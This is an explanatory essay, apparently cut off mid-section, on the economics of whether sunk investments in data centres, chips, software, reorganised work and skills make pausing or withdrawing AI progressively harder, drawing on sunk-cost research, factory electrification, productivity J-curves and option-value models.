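# Whether sunk complementary investments make pausing AI deployment progressively harder

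## What does it mean to say that past investment makes AI harder to pause?

As artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the economy, companies and governments are also spending heavily on data centres, power supply, software, staff training and reorganising work. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) note in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that some experts have called for slowing or pausing the development and adoption of AI, partly to gain time to find dangers and write rules. One worry about waiting is that a pause gets harder to impose as this spending accumulates. The worry draws on the economics of how technologies spread and on a long dispute among economists and psychologists over how people treat money they cannot get back.

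Economists often class AI as a general purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the term its usual meaning of a technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes those sectors' research and development more productive as it improves. They named the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past cases, and semiconductors and computers as current ones. A large language model fits this description because the same model can draft contracts for a law firm and code for a software company, and a better version lets both firms devise services that the older one could not support.

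A general purpose technology pays off only with complementary investment, which is spending on equipment, software, skills or organisation that is worth more when the technology is in use. An insurer that moves its claims handling to AI, for example, buys servers, cleans up decades of records, connects the model to its payment system, retrains its claims staff and changes the chain of approvals. If it later has to stop using AI, it can sell the servers or use them for other work, and the value it recovers is the salvage value of the investment. The retraining and the new chain of approvals are worth little without the AI, and the spending that the insurer cannot recover is the sunk cost.

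"Pausing AI" can mean several things, and the insurer's investment affects each differently. A development pause halts the training of more capable models. It idles some of AI companies' training data centres, but the insurer's system keeps running on its existing model. A deployment pause halts the release of models or their application to new uses, so it keeps a competitor from switching but lets the insurer continue. Only a withdrawal, which removes a system already in use, forces the insurer to abandon what it has built.

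### A worked example

Suppose that the insurer's use of AI will bring society benefits of 100 units and needs a complementary investment of 60, of which the insurer can recover 10 if it stops. The other 50 is sunk. The system may also do harm, for example by refusing valid claims or leaking medical records. Let *h* be the expected harm, which is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For simplicity, assume that all the benefits and harm come after the investment and that running costs are zero.

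Before anyone has invested, going ahead is worth 100 − 60 − *h*, so it is right only if expected harm is below 40. After the investment, continuing is worth 100 − *h* and stopping is worth the salvage value of 10, so stopping is better only if expected harm is above 90, the stopping threshold. In general, with benefits *B*, investment *K* and salvage value *S*, the threshold is *B* − *K* before the investment and *B* − *S* after it. The difference, *K* − *S*, is the sunk cost.

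| Expected harm | Never start | Invest and continue | Invest, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | +10 | −50 |
| 70 | 0 | −30 | −50 |
| 95 | 0 | −55 | −50 |

In the middle row, where harm is between 40 and 90, society should never have started, but once it has started, it does better to continue. This can happen without anyone having made a mistake. For example, the insurer may have invested when the best estimate of harm was 20, and a year later the estimate rose to 70.

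The example follows the textbook rule on past spending, although it can look like a breach. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) states that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". The 60 is included in the first sum but not in the second, which raises the threshold. Before the investment, the insurer had to spend 60 to get the benefits of 100. Now it can get them without that spending, so it only has to weigh them against the harm and the 10 it could get by selling up.

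### Three reasons why stopping gets harder

The example shows one way that past investment makes AI harder to pause, which is by raising the real cost of stopping. Society gives up benefits that it has already paid for and gets back only the salvage value. The cost can exceed those benefits if the old way of working is gone. Suppose the insurer has dismissed its human claims handlers and would have to spend 15 to rebuild the department. That is a switching cost, the cost of moving from one technology or supplier to another. Stopping then brings 10 − 15 = −5, and the stopping threshold rises from 90 to 105. Acemoglu and Lensman study an extreme version, in which some sectors cannot switch back at all once harm appears. In their example, secondary schools may be unable to give up tools like ChatGPT once teachers and pupils have adopted them, even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less.

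The owners of the investment also resist stopping, and they may do so even when society as a whole would gain from it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's account, firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they cause. AI-made disinformation, they point out, could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for a social media platform. Suppose the insurer receives 80 of the 100 in benefits and bears 10 of the harm, whatever the total. Expected harm turns out to be 95, so society should stop. But the insurer would get 70 by continuing and 10 by stopping, so it would pay up to 60 for lawyers and lobbyists to keep the system running. Before it invested, the whole project was worth only 80 − 60 − 10 = 10 to it, so the investment has made its potential loss from a ban six times as large. A government that foresees this may threaten a ban in advance and then not carry it out, a problem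 economists call time inconsistency.

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing because of money already spent, when the future costs and benefits favour stopping. A director commits it at a harm of 95 by arguing that the company must not waste the 60 it has put into the system. One way to check for the fallacy is to imagine a new director who inherits the system without having paid for it. The new director would keep the system at a harm of 70 but, if acting in society's interest, would shut it down at 95. If the old director has the same interest in mind but would continue at 95, he or she is treating past spending itself as a reason to continue.

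Only this last reason is an error of reasoning. Someone who continues at a harm of 70 has calculated correctly. The insurer that fights a ban at 95 has also reasoned correctly about its own interest, and the problem is the gap between what it gains and what others suffer. Persuasion might correct a mistake, as might giving the decision to someone who did not make the original purchase. Neither remedy lowers a real cost, so an owner with 60 at stake needs compensation or an enforceable rule.

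In practice, these reasons occur together. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear executive who explained around 1981 that the industry should start building new plants before its opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, so much steel and concrete would be in place that no sane government would stop construction. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational however compelling it seems, but a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so the work already done does affect whether finishing is worthwhile. The executive was also describing a strategy owners can use to force a government to let them continue, which could work even on officials who don't commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

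### How strong is the fallacy?

The classic evidence comes from an experiment by Arkes and Blumer at Ohio University's theatre. They randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets either the full $15 or $2 or $7 less. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. All the buyers held the same tickets by then, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they used. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

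In a questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would pay for the last 10%. When the company had not yet spent anything on the project, only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on the same idea. Arkes and Blumer saw no economic reason to finish a plane that a competitor had already beaten. But the two questions differed in more than past spending, because finishing meant paying a tenth of the plane's cost and starting meant paying all of it. They reran the second question with a $10 million plane and got the same result. This made the total cost of the two planes equal, but starting now required $10 million while finishing still required only $1 million.

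Later experimenters have had trouble finding the effect when the stakes are real. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that a higher ticket price may have suggested to the theatregoers that the plays were better. In their own online study, 1,806 people bought entry to a paid counting task, knowing the possible prices but learning only afterwards which one they would pay. A price $2 higher kept them at the task 1.1 minutes longer, on an average of about 14 minutes, a result of borderline statistical significance. They also varied how long YouTube viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement, and found no overall effect on how long people watched. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios, but with real incentives it reversed, and participants who had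 put in more at first were less likely to continue.

By contrast, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) reviewed the whole field up to 2013 in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*. They pooled 98 measurements and found clear evidence of the sunk-cost effect, though its size depends on the kind of decision. Familiarity with economics did not reduce it.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) is the most telling study for a question about corporate spending on AI. It examines mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so stock market movements between signing and completion change the final price for reasons unrelated to the quality of the purchase. Guenzel compared deals from the same year that met with different market movements. A cost increase from the lower to the upper quartile reduced by 8 to 9% the rate at which buyers later sold the acquired business.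 The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the deal was still in office, and it shrank by 30 to 50% once that person left. Market swings that did not alter the price paid did not predict later sales. So sunk costs do influence experienced executives, even with large sums at stake, but an effect of 8 to 9% is far too small to make a bad investment permanent.

A further objection is that much of what passes for the fallacy is sensible. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that past spending can rationally affect a decision through the information it carries, through reputation, and through limits on money and time. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes the reasoning about information from an earlier version of their paper. When nobody knows a project's total cost in advance, each further dollar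 has some chance of completing it, given that the earlier dollars did not. If that chance rises as spending mounts, a large past outlay is a sign that success is near, but if it falls, the same outlay is a reason to quit. Past spending is uninformative only if the chance stays constant.

Reputation matters more for governments. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, reports that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed, and that people persist less when they have no audience or obligation. A minister who refuses to halt a failing programme may therefore have judged voters correctly. Branwen makes a similar point about Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the fallacy one of its names, by distinguishing sunk costs to the nation from sunk costs to the politicians and officials in charge, who had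 their own reasons to continue. Such cases belong under resistance by interested parties, even when they look like mere stubbornness from outside.

In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) found that the effect was smaller when continuing would hurt other people, which is the usual argument for a pause. The sunk-cost fallacy probably makes AI somewhat harder to stop, mostly in firms whose current leaders made the investment. The case that pausing gets harder has to rest mainly on real costs and owners' resistance.

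### What "progressively" requires

A single investment raises the stopping threshold once, so pausing keeps getting harder only if investment continues. Suppose the insurer spends its 60 in two halves and can recover 5 from each. After the first half, continuing means paying another 30 for benefits of 100, so it is worth 70 − *h*, while stopping is worth 5. The threshold is therefore 65, up from 40 before any spending. The second half raises it to 90, where it stays unless the insurer invests more.

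Whether having more users makes a pause harder to justify depends on the source of the harm. Ten such insurers have sunk 500 between them, but if each does its own separate harm, the right decision for all ten is the same as for one. If the harm instead comes from the underlying model and would be equally large however many firms used it, the total stopping threshold rises from 90 to 900 while the harm stays the same. The owners' resistance grows in either case, because ten firms now each have 60 to defend.

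The investment must also be specific to AI. If the insurer could recover 50 of its 60 by turning the equipment and skills to other work, the stopping threshold would be 50, only 10 above the level at which it should have started. The investment must last as well. If the system wears out completely and the insurer has to spend the 60 again to earn the next 100 of benefits, nothing is sunk at that moment and the threshold is back at 40. Assets that need replacing every few years therefore return the threshold to its starting level regularly, whereas a building or a settled way of working may keep it higher for decades.

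Finally, there must be no good substitute. If a safer method of handling claims would bring a net gain of 20 after all changeover costs, stopping AI is worth 10 + 20 = 30, and the stopping threshold drops from 90 to 70. If that method had been available from the start, the starting threshold would also have dropped, from 40 to 20, and the gap would still be 50. The gap narrows if the substitute appears only after the investment. If the old method decays, as it does when experienced claims handlers retire and nobody trains replacements, the stopping threshold keeps rising even if the insurer spends nothing more on AI.

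## What gets built around AI, and how long does it last?

The extent to which past spending raises the stopping threshold for AI depends on what companies have bought or built to go with it, how long those things last and what else they can be used for. Data centres are the most visible part. Much of the rest is new routines and know-how that don't appear on balance sheets, so economists have had to infer its size from history and from how firms behave.

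### Why electric motors needed new factories

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that a general purpose technology creates opportunities that its users must invent ways to exploit. Makers and users also depend on each other. A better language model makes it worthwhile for an insurer to redesign its claims handling. Once it has, the insurer will pay more for the next model, which gives the maker a reason to improve it. Spending by makers and users therefore tends to grow together, often slowly at first because each side is waiting for the other to invest.

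The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), his reply to colleagues who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. In 1899, about 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his power station in Lower Manhattan, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

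In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who bought electric motors changed little else at first. They used "group drive", in which one motor turned a section of shaft that powered several machines. They later moved to "unit drive", which gives each machine its own motor and eliminates the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole transition from 1880 to 1930 and argues that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

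That extra output came from rebuilding the factory around the motors. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that unit drive let owners build on a single storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to support shafting, and arrange machines in the order the work reached them. Owners could also alter one department without shutting the whole plant.

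But most owners already had a factory that worked. David and Wright argue that electrification was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace serviceable plants designed for steam and water power. A mill owner in 1905 made the same calculation as the insurer that keeps a system it would not buy again. When investment picked up in the 1920s, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity growth rose from less than 1% a year over the previous three decades to more than 5% a year. David and Wright attribute part of this increase to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers were also reorganising work in response to these changes.

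Investment in steam thus delayed electricity for a generation. Once owners had rebuilt for unit drive, their new investment would have made it hard to return to steam, because the new buildings were too light to carry the heavy shafts that steam power required.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes up working time before it brings any benefit, and national accounts mostly do not count it as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this distorts productivity figures. Suppose the insurer has 100 employees, who each handle one unit of claims a year. In the first year, it takes ten of them off claims to redesign the process and train their colleagues. Statisticians see 90 units of output from 100 workers and record a 10% fall in productivity. But the insurer has also produced a new way of working, worth roughly the ten units it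 gave up, so its true output has not fallen.

Two years later, all 100 employees are back on claims and handle 115 units. Statisticians record a 15% gain over the starting point, but part of it is the ordinary return on an investment they never counted. If a machine costing ten units would normally earn three a year, three of the extra 15 units are a return on capital and only 12 are a gain in productivity. Recorded productivity first dips below its true level and later grows faster than true productivity, forming a J shape on a graph.

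The gap between true and recorded growth in any year is roughly the growth of unrecorded investment, weighted by its share of output, minus the growth of the stock of unrecorded assets, weighted by the share of income those assets earn. Early on, investment is rising quickly and the stock is small, so recorded growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps earning income, so recorded growth is too high. The errors roughly cancel once investment and the stock grow at the same steady rate.

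Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this to American data on computer hardware and software and estimated that, by the end of 2017, total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it) was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. Decades into the computer age, then, firms held a large stock of computer-related routines and know-how that official statistics missed. One weakness of the estimate is that it infers the value of these assets from share prices, which also reflect market power and investors' hopes. But if AI follows a similar pattern, figures for data-centre spending leave out much of what a withdrawal would destroy.

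The dip may be real rather than a measurement error. In the model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general purpose technology starts a cycle in which output at first grows slowly or even falls, and growth picks up only once enough compatible inputs exist.

### What firms that use AI have changed so far

Firms that adopted AI have already had real losses of this kind. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, collected with the US Census Bureau. Productivity fell after firms introduced AI into production and rose later. In the meantime, the adopters accumulated half-finished goods, bought industrial robots and cut jobs, so the losses reflected disruption in the factories as well as gaps in the statistics. Early adopters that got through the initial losses eventually grew faster on average.

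A pause would hurt a firm most at the bottom of the J-curve, when it has paid to reorganize around AI but has not yet seen the gains. AI's visible benefits are also smallest at that point, so measuring them would understate what the firm stands to lose.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of manufacturing plants used any AI as of 2021, based on a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants. These data predate ChatGPT. AI adoption was more closely associated with cloud computing and predictive analytics than with older on-premises computer systems. Cloud computing and predictive analytics have many other uses, so some of what AI depends on would stay useful without it.

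European firms seem to have gone through less upheaval. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%, with no job losses at those firms. Medium-sized and large firms get most of the gain, and firms need to invest in software, data or training for the full gain. In a pause, a European firm that still has its staff could return to its old methods more easily than an American plant that has let workers go.

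The newest evidence comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade large American companies' annual filings from 1 (no sign of AI in use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4. Technology firms made up two thirds of these two groups. Profit margins followed a J-shape as adoption deepened. Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and either revenue per employee or capital spending, and they make no causal claims.

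They also cite a Census Bureau survey from late April 2026, in which 19.8% of American businesses had used AI for some purpose in the previous two weeks. Using AI is much more common than rebuilding a company around it. If the filings are a fair guide, only about one large company in nine had rebuilt itself around AI by 2025, so most of the reorganisation that would make AI hard to remove from ordinary businesses had not happened yet.

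### Six layers of investment

Investment in AI ranges from chips to habits. The table gives a rough lifespan for each layer and shows what would remain useful if a single model disappeared, and what would if all AI stopped.

| Layer | Rough life | If one model stops | If all AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 to 6 years | Run another model | Some scientific computing and graphics |
| Buildings | Decades, less for cooling equipment | No change | Ordinary cloud computing |
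| Power and grid | Decades | No change | Other customers, if any are nearby |
| Software and agents | Months to years | Adapt to another model | Cleaned-up data and some connections |
| Reorganised work | Years | Mostly carries over | Little |
| Skills | Years, with practice | Mostly carry over | Knowledge of the trade, if it has not faded |

The physical layers cost the most. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, all at Microsoft, cite a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, about three quarters of it for AI. By October, the first four companies' plans alone added up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Ownership is also concentrated. Yu and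 colleagues found that fewer than half a dozen companies account for the technology sector's exceptional capital spending.

Chips age faster than anything else built around AI. The economist Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, warns that specialised processors may be economically obsolete within two or three years. Amazon assumes a longer life in its accounts, but in its 2024 annual report it cut the figure for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Storm also predicted that making models larger would stop making them much better, but models have since improved rapidly. His warning about chips still holds despite that error, because faster progress makes old equipment obsolete sooner.

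How much value an owner could still get from its chips depends on the kind of pause. St. Amant and colleagues note that hardware is scarce and that the big cloud companies can use the same hardware to develop models, run them for customers or rent out by the hour. A company that had to stop training new models could therefore use many of its chips to run existing ones. A development pause might even keep chips useful for longer. Chip designers match each generation to the model designs of the day, according to St. Amant and colleagues, so if those designs stopped changing, one cause of obsolescence would weaken. Halting all AI would free up far more chips than scientists and film studios could use.

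Buildings take longer to build and last much longer. Storm estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, and expects that time to increase. The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). Such a building could house ordinary cloud servers, but much of the cooling and power equipment that AI chips need would go unused.

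The equipment that supplies data centres with electricity extends well beyond the companies' own sites. The world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge*, 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Power lines and substations last for decades and can supply a factory or a town as readily as a data centre.

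The remaining layers have no comparable totals, because companies rarely report them separately. An insurer's software layer might include an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as checking a claim against the policy and then arranging payment. The insurer may have to adjust and retest the agent whenever the model's maker replaces the model. The records it cleaned up for the agent stay useful much longer. Reorganised work and skills carry over well between models but badly to a workplace without AI. These changes may also be the hardest to reverse quickly, because the people who knew the old procedures have left or moved on.

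### Money spent and money promised

Reported figures for what technology companies have promised to spend are much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

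A promised investment is sunk only to the extent that the company cannot get out of it. Suppose the insurer has signed contracts for its 60 units of investment but has paid nothing, and can cancel for a fee of 15. Continuing is worth 100 − 60 − *h* and stopping is worth −15, so the stopping threshold is 55, compared with 40 before it signs and 90 after it has spent the money. If it has no right to cancel, the threshold is 90 as soon as it signs, because it must pay the 60 either way and can recover only 10 by reselling what it receives. How much of the $3 trillion the companies could cancel, and at what price, depends on contracts that are mostly private.

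The thresholds of 55 and 90 apply only to the insurer. For society, a cancellation fee is mainly a transfer, because the supplier receives what the insurer pays, and the steel and labour can go to other projects. The same is true of rent on a 30-year lease. Signed contracts can therefore give companies strong reasons to fight a pause without adding much to what society would lose from one, unless suppliers have already built something that nobody else wants. The $3 trillion is a better guide to the companies' motives than to society's losses. It may also help explain the motives of governments that count on the spending for growth and financial stability.

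### What happens when equipment wears out

When an asset needs replacing, its owner can choose again whether to continue. Suppose the insurer spends 40 of its 60 on chips with no resale value and 20 on a building with a grid connection, and can recover 10 of that 20. Just after the investment, the stopping threshold is 90, as before. When the chips wear out, the insurer must spend another 40 to earn the next 100 of benefits. Continuing is then worth 60 − *h* and stopping is still worth 10, so the threshold falls to 50. If the building and grid connection wore out at the same time as the chips, the threshold would fall to 40.

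The last 10 units come from the part of the building and connection that the insurer cannot resell. If another business would pay the full 20 for them, stopping would be worth 20, and the threshold when the chips need replacing would be 40, the level at which the insurer should have started. A long-lived asset therefore keeps the threshold up only if it has no good second use. Chips raise the threshold steeply for a few years, while a grid connection has a smaller effect that can last for decades, or no effect if there is a ready buyer.

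How easily a grid connection could be sold depends on whether one company halts its AI work or all of them do. According to the International Energy Agency, planned data centres in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, so a company that gave up a connection there would quickly find a buyer. But many of the likely buyers would want it for other AI data centres, and a halt to all AI would remove their demand. The connection would then be worth only what factories, households or ordinary data centres in the area would pay.

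Large companies also replace their chips gradually. If chips last four years and an owner replaces a quarter of them every year, the chips have two years left on average. To run the same number for the next four years, the owner needs to buy only half as much as it would if it started from scratch, or 20 instead of 40. The threshold then stays at around 70 and never drops to 50.

Rapid growth raises the threshold further. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, at least half of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than nine months old. Chips with a four-year life would be about one year old on average, so the owner would have to buy only a quarter as much as at the start, or 10, and the threshold would be close to 80.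 If sales levelled off, the stock would age and the threshold would fall gradually towards 70, even if companies still spent heavily on replacements. This part of the cost of stopping would therefore shrink when growth slowed.

### Changing the model is getting cheaper

Software has long tied companies to their suppliers, because rewriting a large program could take a team years. AI has cut that time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used programming tool with about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support,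 put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Both projects rewrote a program in another language rather than replacing one company's model with another's. Connecting an insurer's claims system to a different model is similar work, though, so its cost has probably fallen too. Suppose a rival model would bring the same benefits of 100 with an expected harm of 20, and all the insurer's other investments would carry over. If the switch costs 30, it is worth 100 − 20 − 30 = 50, so the insurer should switch once its present model's expected harm exceeds 50. If AI cuts the cost of switching to 3, that threshold falls to 23. Testing the new model on real claims would still take time, and this may become the main expense.

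Cheap rewriting helps when one model is dangerous and another is not, as when a single product is withdrawn or a customer changes supplier, like the Pentagon when it removed Claude. It doesn't help if all the available models share the same danger, because the insurer would then have to go back to working without AI. The threshold would stay at 90, or at 105 if the insurer must first rebuild its claims department. A general halt might also take away the AI that made rewriting cheap.

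### When people lose the skill

Returning to work without AI can get harder even in workplaces that lay nobody off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

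The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

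Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had come to rely on the system and become less attentive without it. The study's design cannot establish this, because the doctors saw different patients in the two periods and their working conditions may also have changed. Caution is especially warranted because, in the later period, the doctors found growths in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. Loss of skill might explain that too, if the system made up for only part of it, but so might a change in the patients or a heavier workload.

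Taken at face value, the figures show how adopting an AI system can make it harmful to stop using it. In the later period, switching the system off would have lowered detection from 25.3% to 22.4%, although the same doctors had reached 28.4% before they used it. This harm depends on how quickly the doctors would recover their old skill, which Budzyń and colleagues did not measure, and on whether younger colleagues who train with AI acquire that skill at all. It does not depend on how much the hospital paid for the system.

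## When should a risky technology be adopted slowly?

A hospital or an insurer has a reason to hesitate before adopting AI if it may be unable to return to its old methods. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s, when they studied whether to build on wilderness, and since 2023 several have applied it to AI. These economists agree that difficulty of reversal matters but disagree about whether it calls for waiting, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

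### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land whose value as wilderness is uncertain. Developing the land destroys the wilderness permanently, but a decision to preserve it can be reversed later. If people expect to learn more in the meantime, a development project's expected benefits must exceed its expected costs by some margin to justify going ahead, even when the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached a similar result and named it the irreversibility effect. The option value of waiting is the gain from delaying a hard-to-reverse step until more is known.

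The insurer can again gain benefits of 100 from an investment of 60 with a salvage value of 10, and we assume that it acts in society's interest. The harm will be either 0 or 120, with equal chance, and the insurer will learn which before any benefit arrives. If it invests now and the system is safe, it gains 100 − 60 = 40. If the system is harmful, continuing would bring 100 − 120 = −20, so the insurer sells the investment for 10 and loses 50. Investing now is therefore worth −5 on average. If the insurer waits until it knows the harm, it gains 40 when the system is safe and loses nothing when it is harmful, an average of 20.

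| | Salvage value 10 | Salvage value 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | −5 | 15 |
| Wait for the news, then decide | 20 | 20 |
| Never invest | 0 | 0 |

Waiting beats investing now by half the sunk cost, because there is an even chance of bad news, and the insurer would then lose that money if it had already invested. With a salvage value of 50, the sunk cost is only 10, yet waiting is still better by 5. The two would tie only if the insurer could recover the whole 60. Davis argues more generally in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* that slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones. But the size of the sunk cost matters when delay reduces the benefits. If they fall from 100 to 88, waiting is worth 14, slightly less than the 15 from investing now with a salvage value of 50, but far more than the −5 from investing now with a salvage value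 of 10.

News is also more useful before the investment than after it. Suppose the bad outcome were a harm of 80, between the starting threshold of 40 and the stopping threshold of 90. An insurer that had waited would stay out after learning this, but one that had already invested would continue.

All of this depends on the insurer getting new information while it waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information comes with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the harm of an AI system shows only in use, the insurer learns nothing by waiting and must choose between investing now and never investing. The break-even salvage value is 20, so the insurer should never invest at 10 and should invest at once at 50.

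A small trial may let the insurer learn about the harm while risking less money. If it could run the system on a tenth of its claims for a tenth of the cost, and the trial reliably revealed the harm, it would lose 5 instead of 50 when the system turned out to be harmful. Starting with the trial would be worth 17.5, nearly as much as waiting for free information. But some harms appear only when most of an industry uses a system, or only after years, and a short trial would miss them.

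### Caution can also be hard to undo

Precautions may also involve sunk costs. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) studies when a government should cut pollution and finds two opposing irreversibilities. Pollution that lingers for decades is a reason to act early. But environmental rules also force firms to spend money they cannot recover, for example on scrubbers for coal-burning power stations, which is a reason to wait until the harm is clearer.

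In one of his examples, firms emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disperses annually. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. Ending the emissions would cost $2 billion, all of it sunk. At a discount rate of 4%, the harm avoided is worth $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours acting at once, for a gain of $0.5 billion. But the harm per ton fluctuates unpredictably and may fall. Keeping the decision open is worth $0.78 billion, more than the gain from acting now, so the government should wait until the yearly harm reaches $32 a ton. This is twice the $16 at which acting would be worthwhile if the future were certain.

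If the pollutant had dispersed more slowly, the government should have acted sooner. Pindyck also describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which faster learning calls for lower emissions at first if cutting them requires no unrecoverable spending. If it does require such spending, uncertainty can raise or lower the best level of emissions. So uncertainty does not always favour caution, and much depends on what the precaution itself would destroy.

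The same is true of stopping AI. Suppose that the insurer has already invested when new evidence suggests that the harm is either 0 or 200, with equal chance. Expected harm is 100, above the stopping threshold of 90, so the insurer should not carry on as before. If it sells the system, it gets 10 immediately and can invest again for a gain of 40 if the system later proves safe, so selling is worth 10 + 20 = 30. If it instead switches the system off and keeps it until the facts are clear, it has an even chance of gaining the full 100 and an even chance of selling for 10, which is worth 55. Suspending is worth 25 more because it avoids an even chance of having to sink another 50. While the facts are unclear, a suspension that preserves the investment can be a much cheaper precaution than a withdrawal, provided the insurer has some other way to handle claims in the meantime.

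### How fast should AI spread through the economy?

Economists including Jones, Growiec and Prettner have built models that weigh faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman instead ask how quickly a risky technology should spread across sectors.

In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at an unpredictable time, and from then on each sector still using the technology does damage every year worth at least as much as its output. Sectors that can return to the old technology do so immediately and at no cost. The others must keep using the new one, and nobody knows beforehand which sectors those will be. Society learns about the risk from the passage of time alone, because each year without a disaster makes it less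 likely that one is coming.

A sector should adopt when the extra output it gains in a year exceeds the loss it risks in that year:

*N* − *O* > *p* × *q* × [*O* / (*r* − *g*) + (*D* − *N*) / (*r* − *G*)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and *D* is the yearly damage the new technology would do after a disaster. *p* is the chance of a disaster within the year, and *q* is the chance that the sector would then be stuck with the new technology. *r* is the discount rate, and *g* and *G* are the growth rates of the old and the new technology. The bracket is society's loss if the sector is stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the future damage in excess of the new technology's output.

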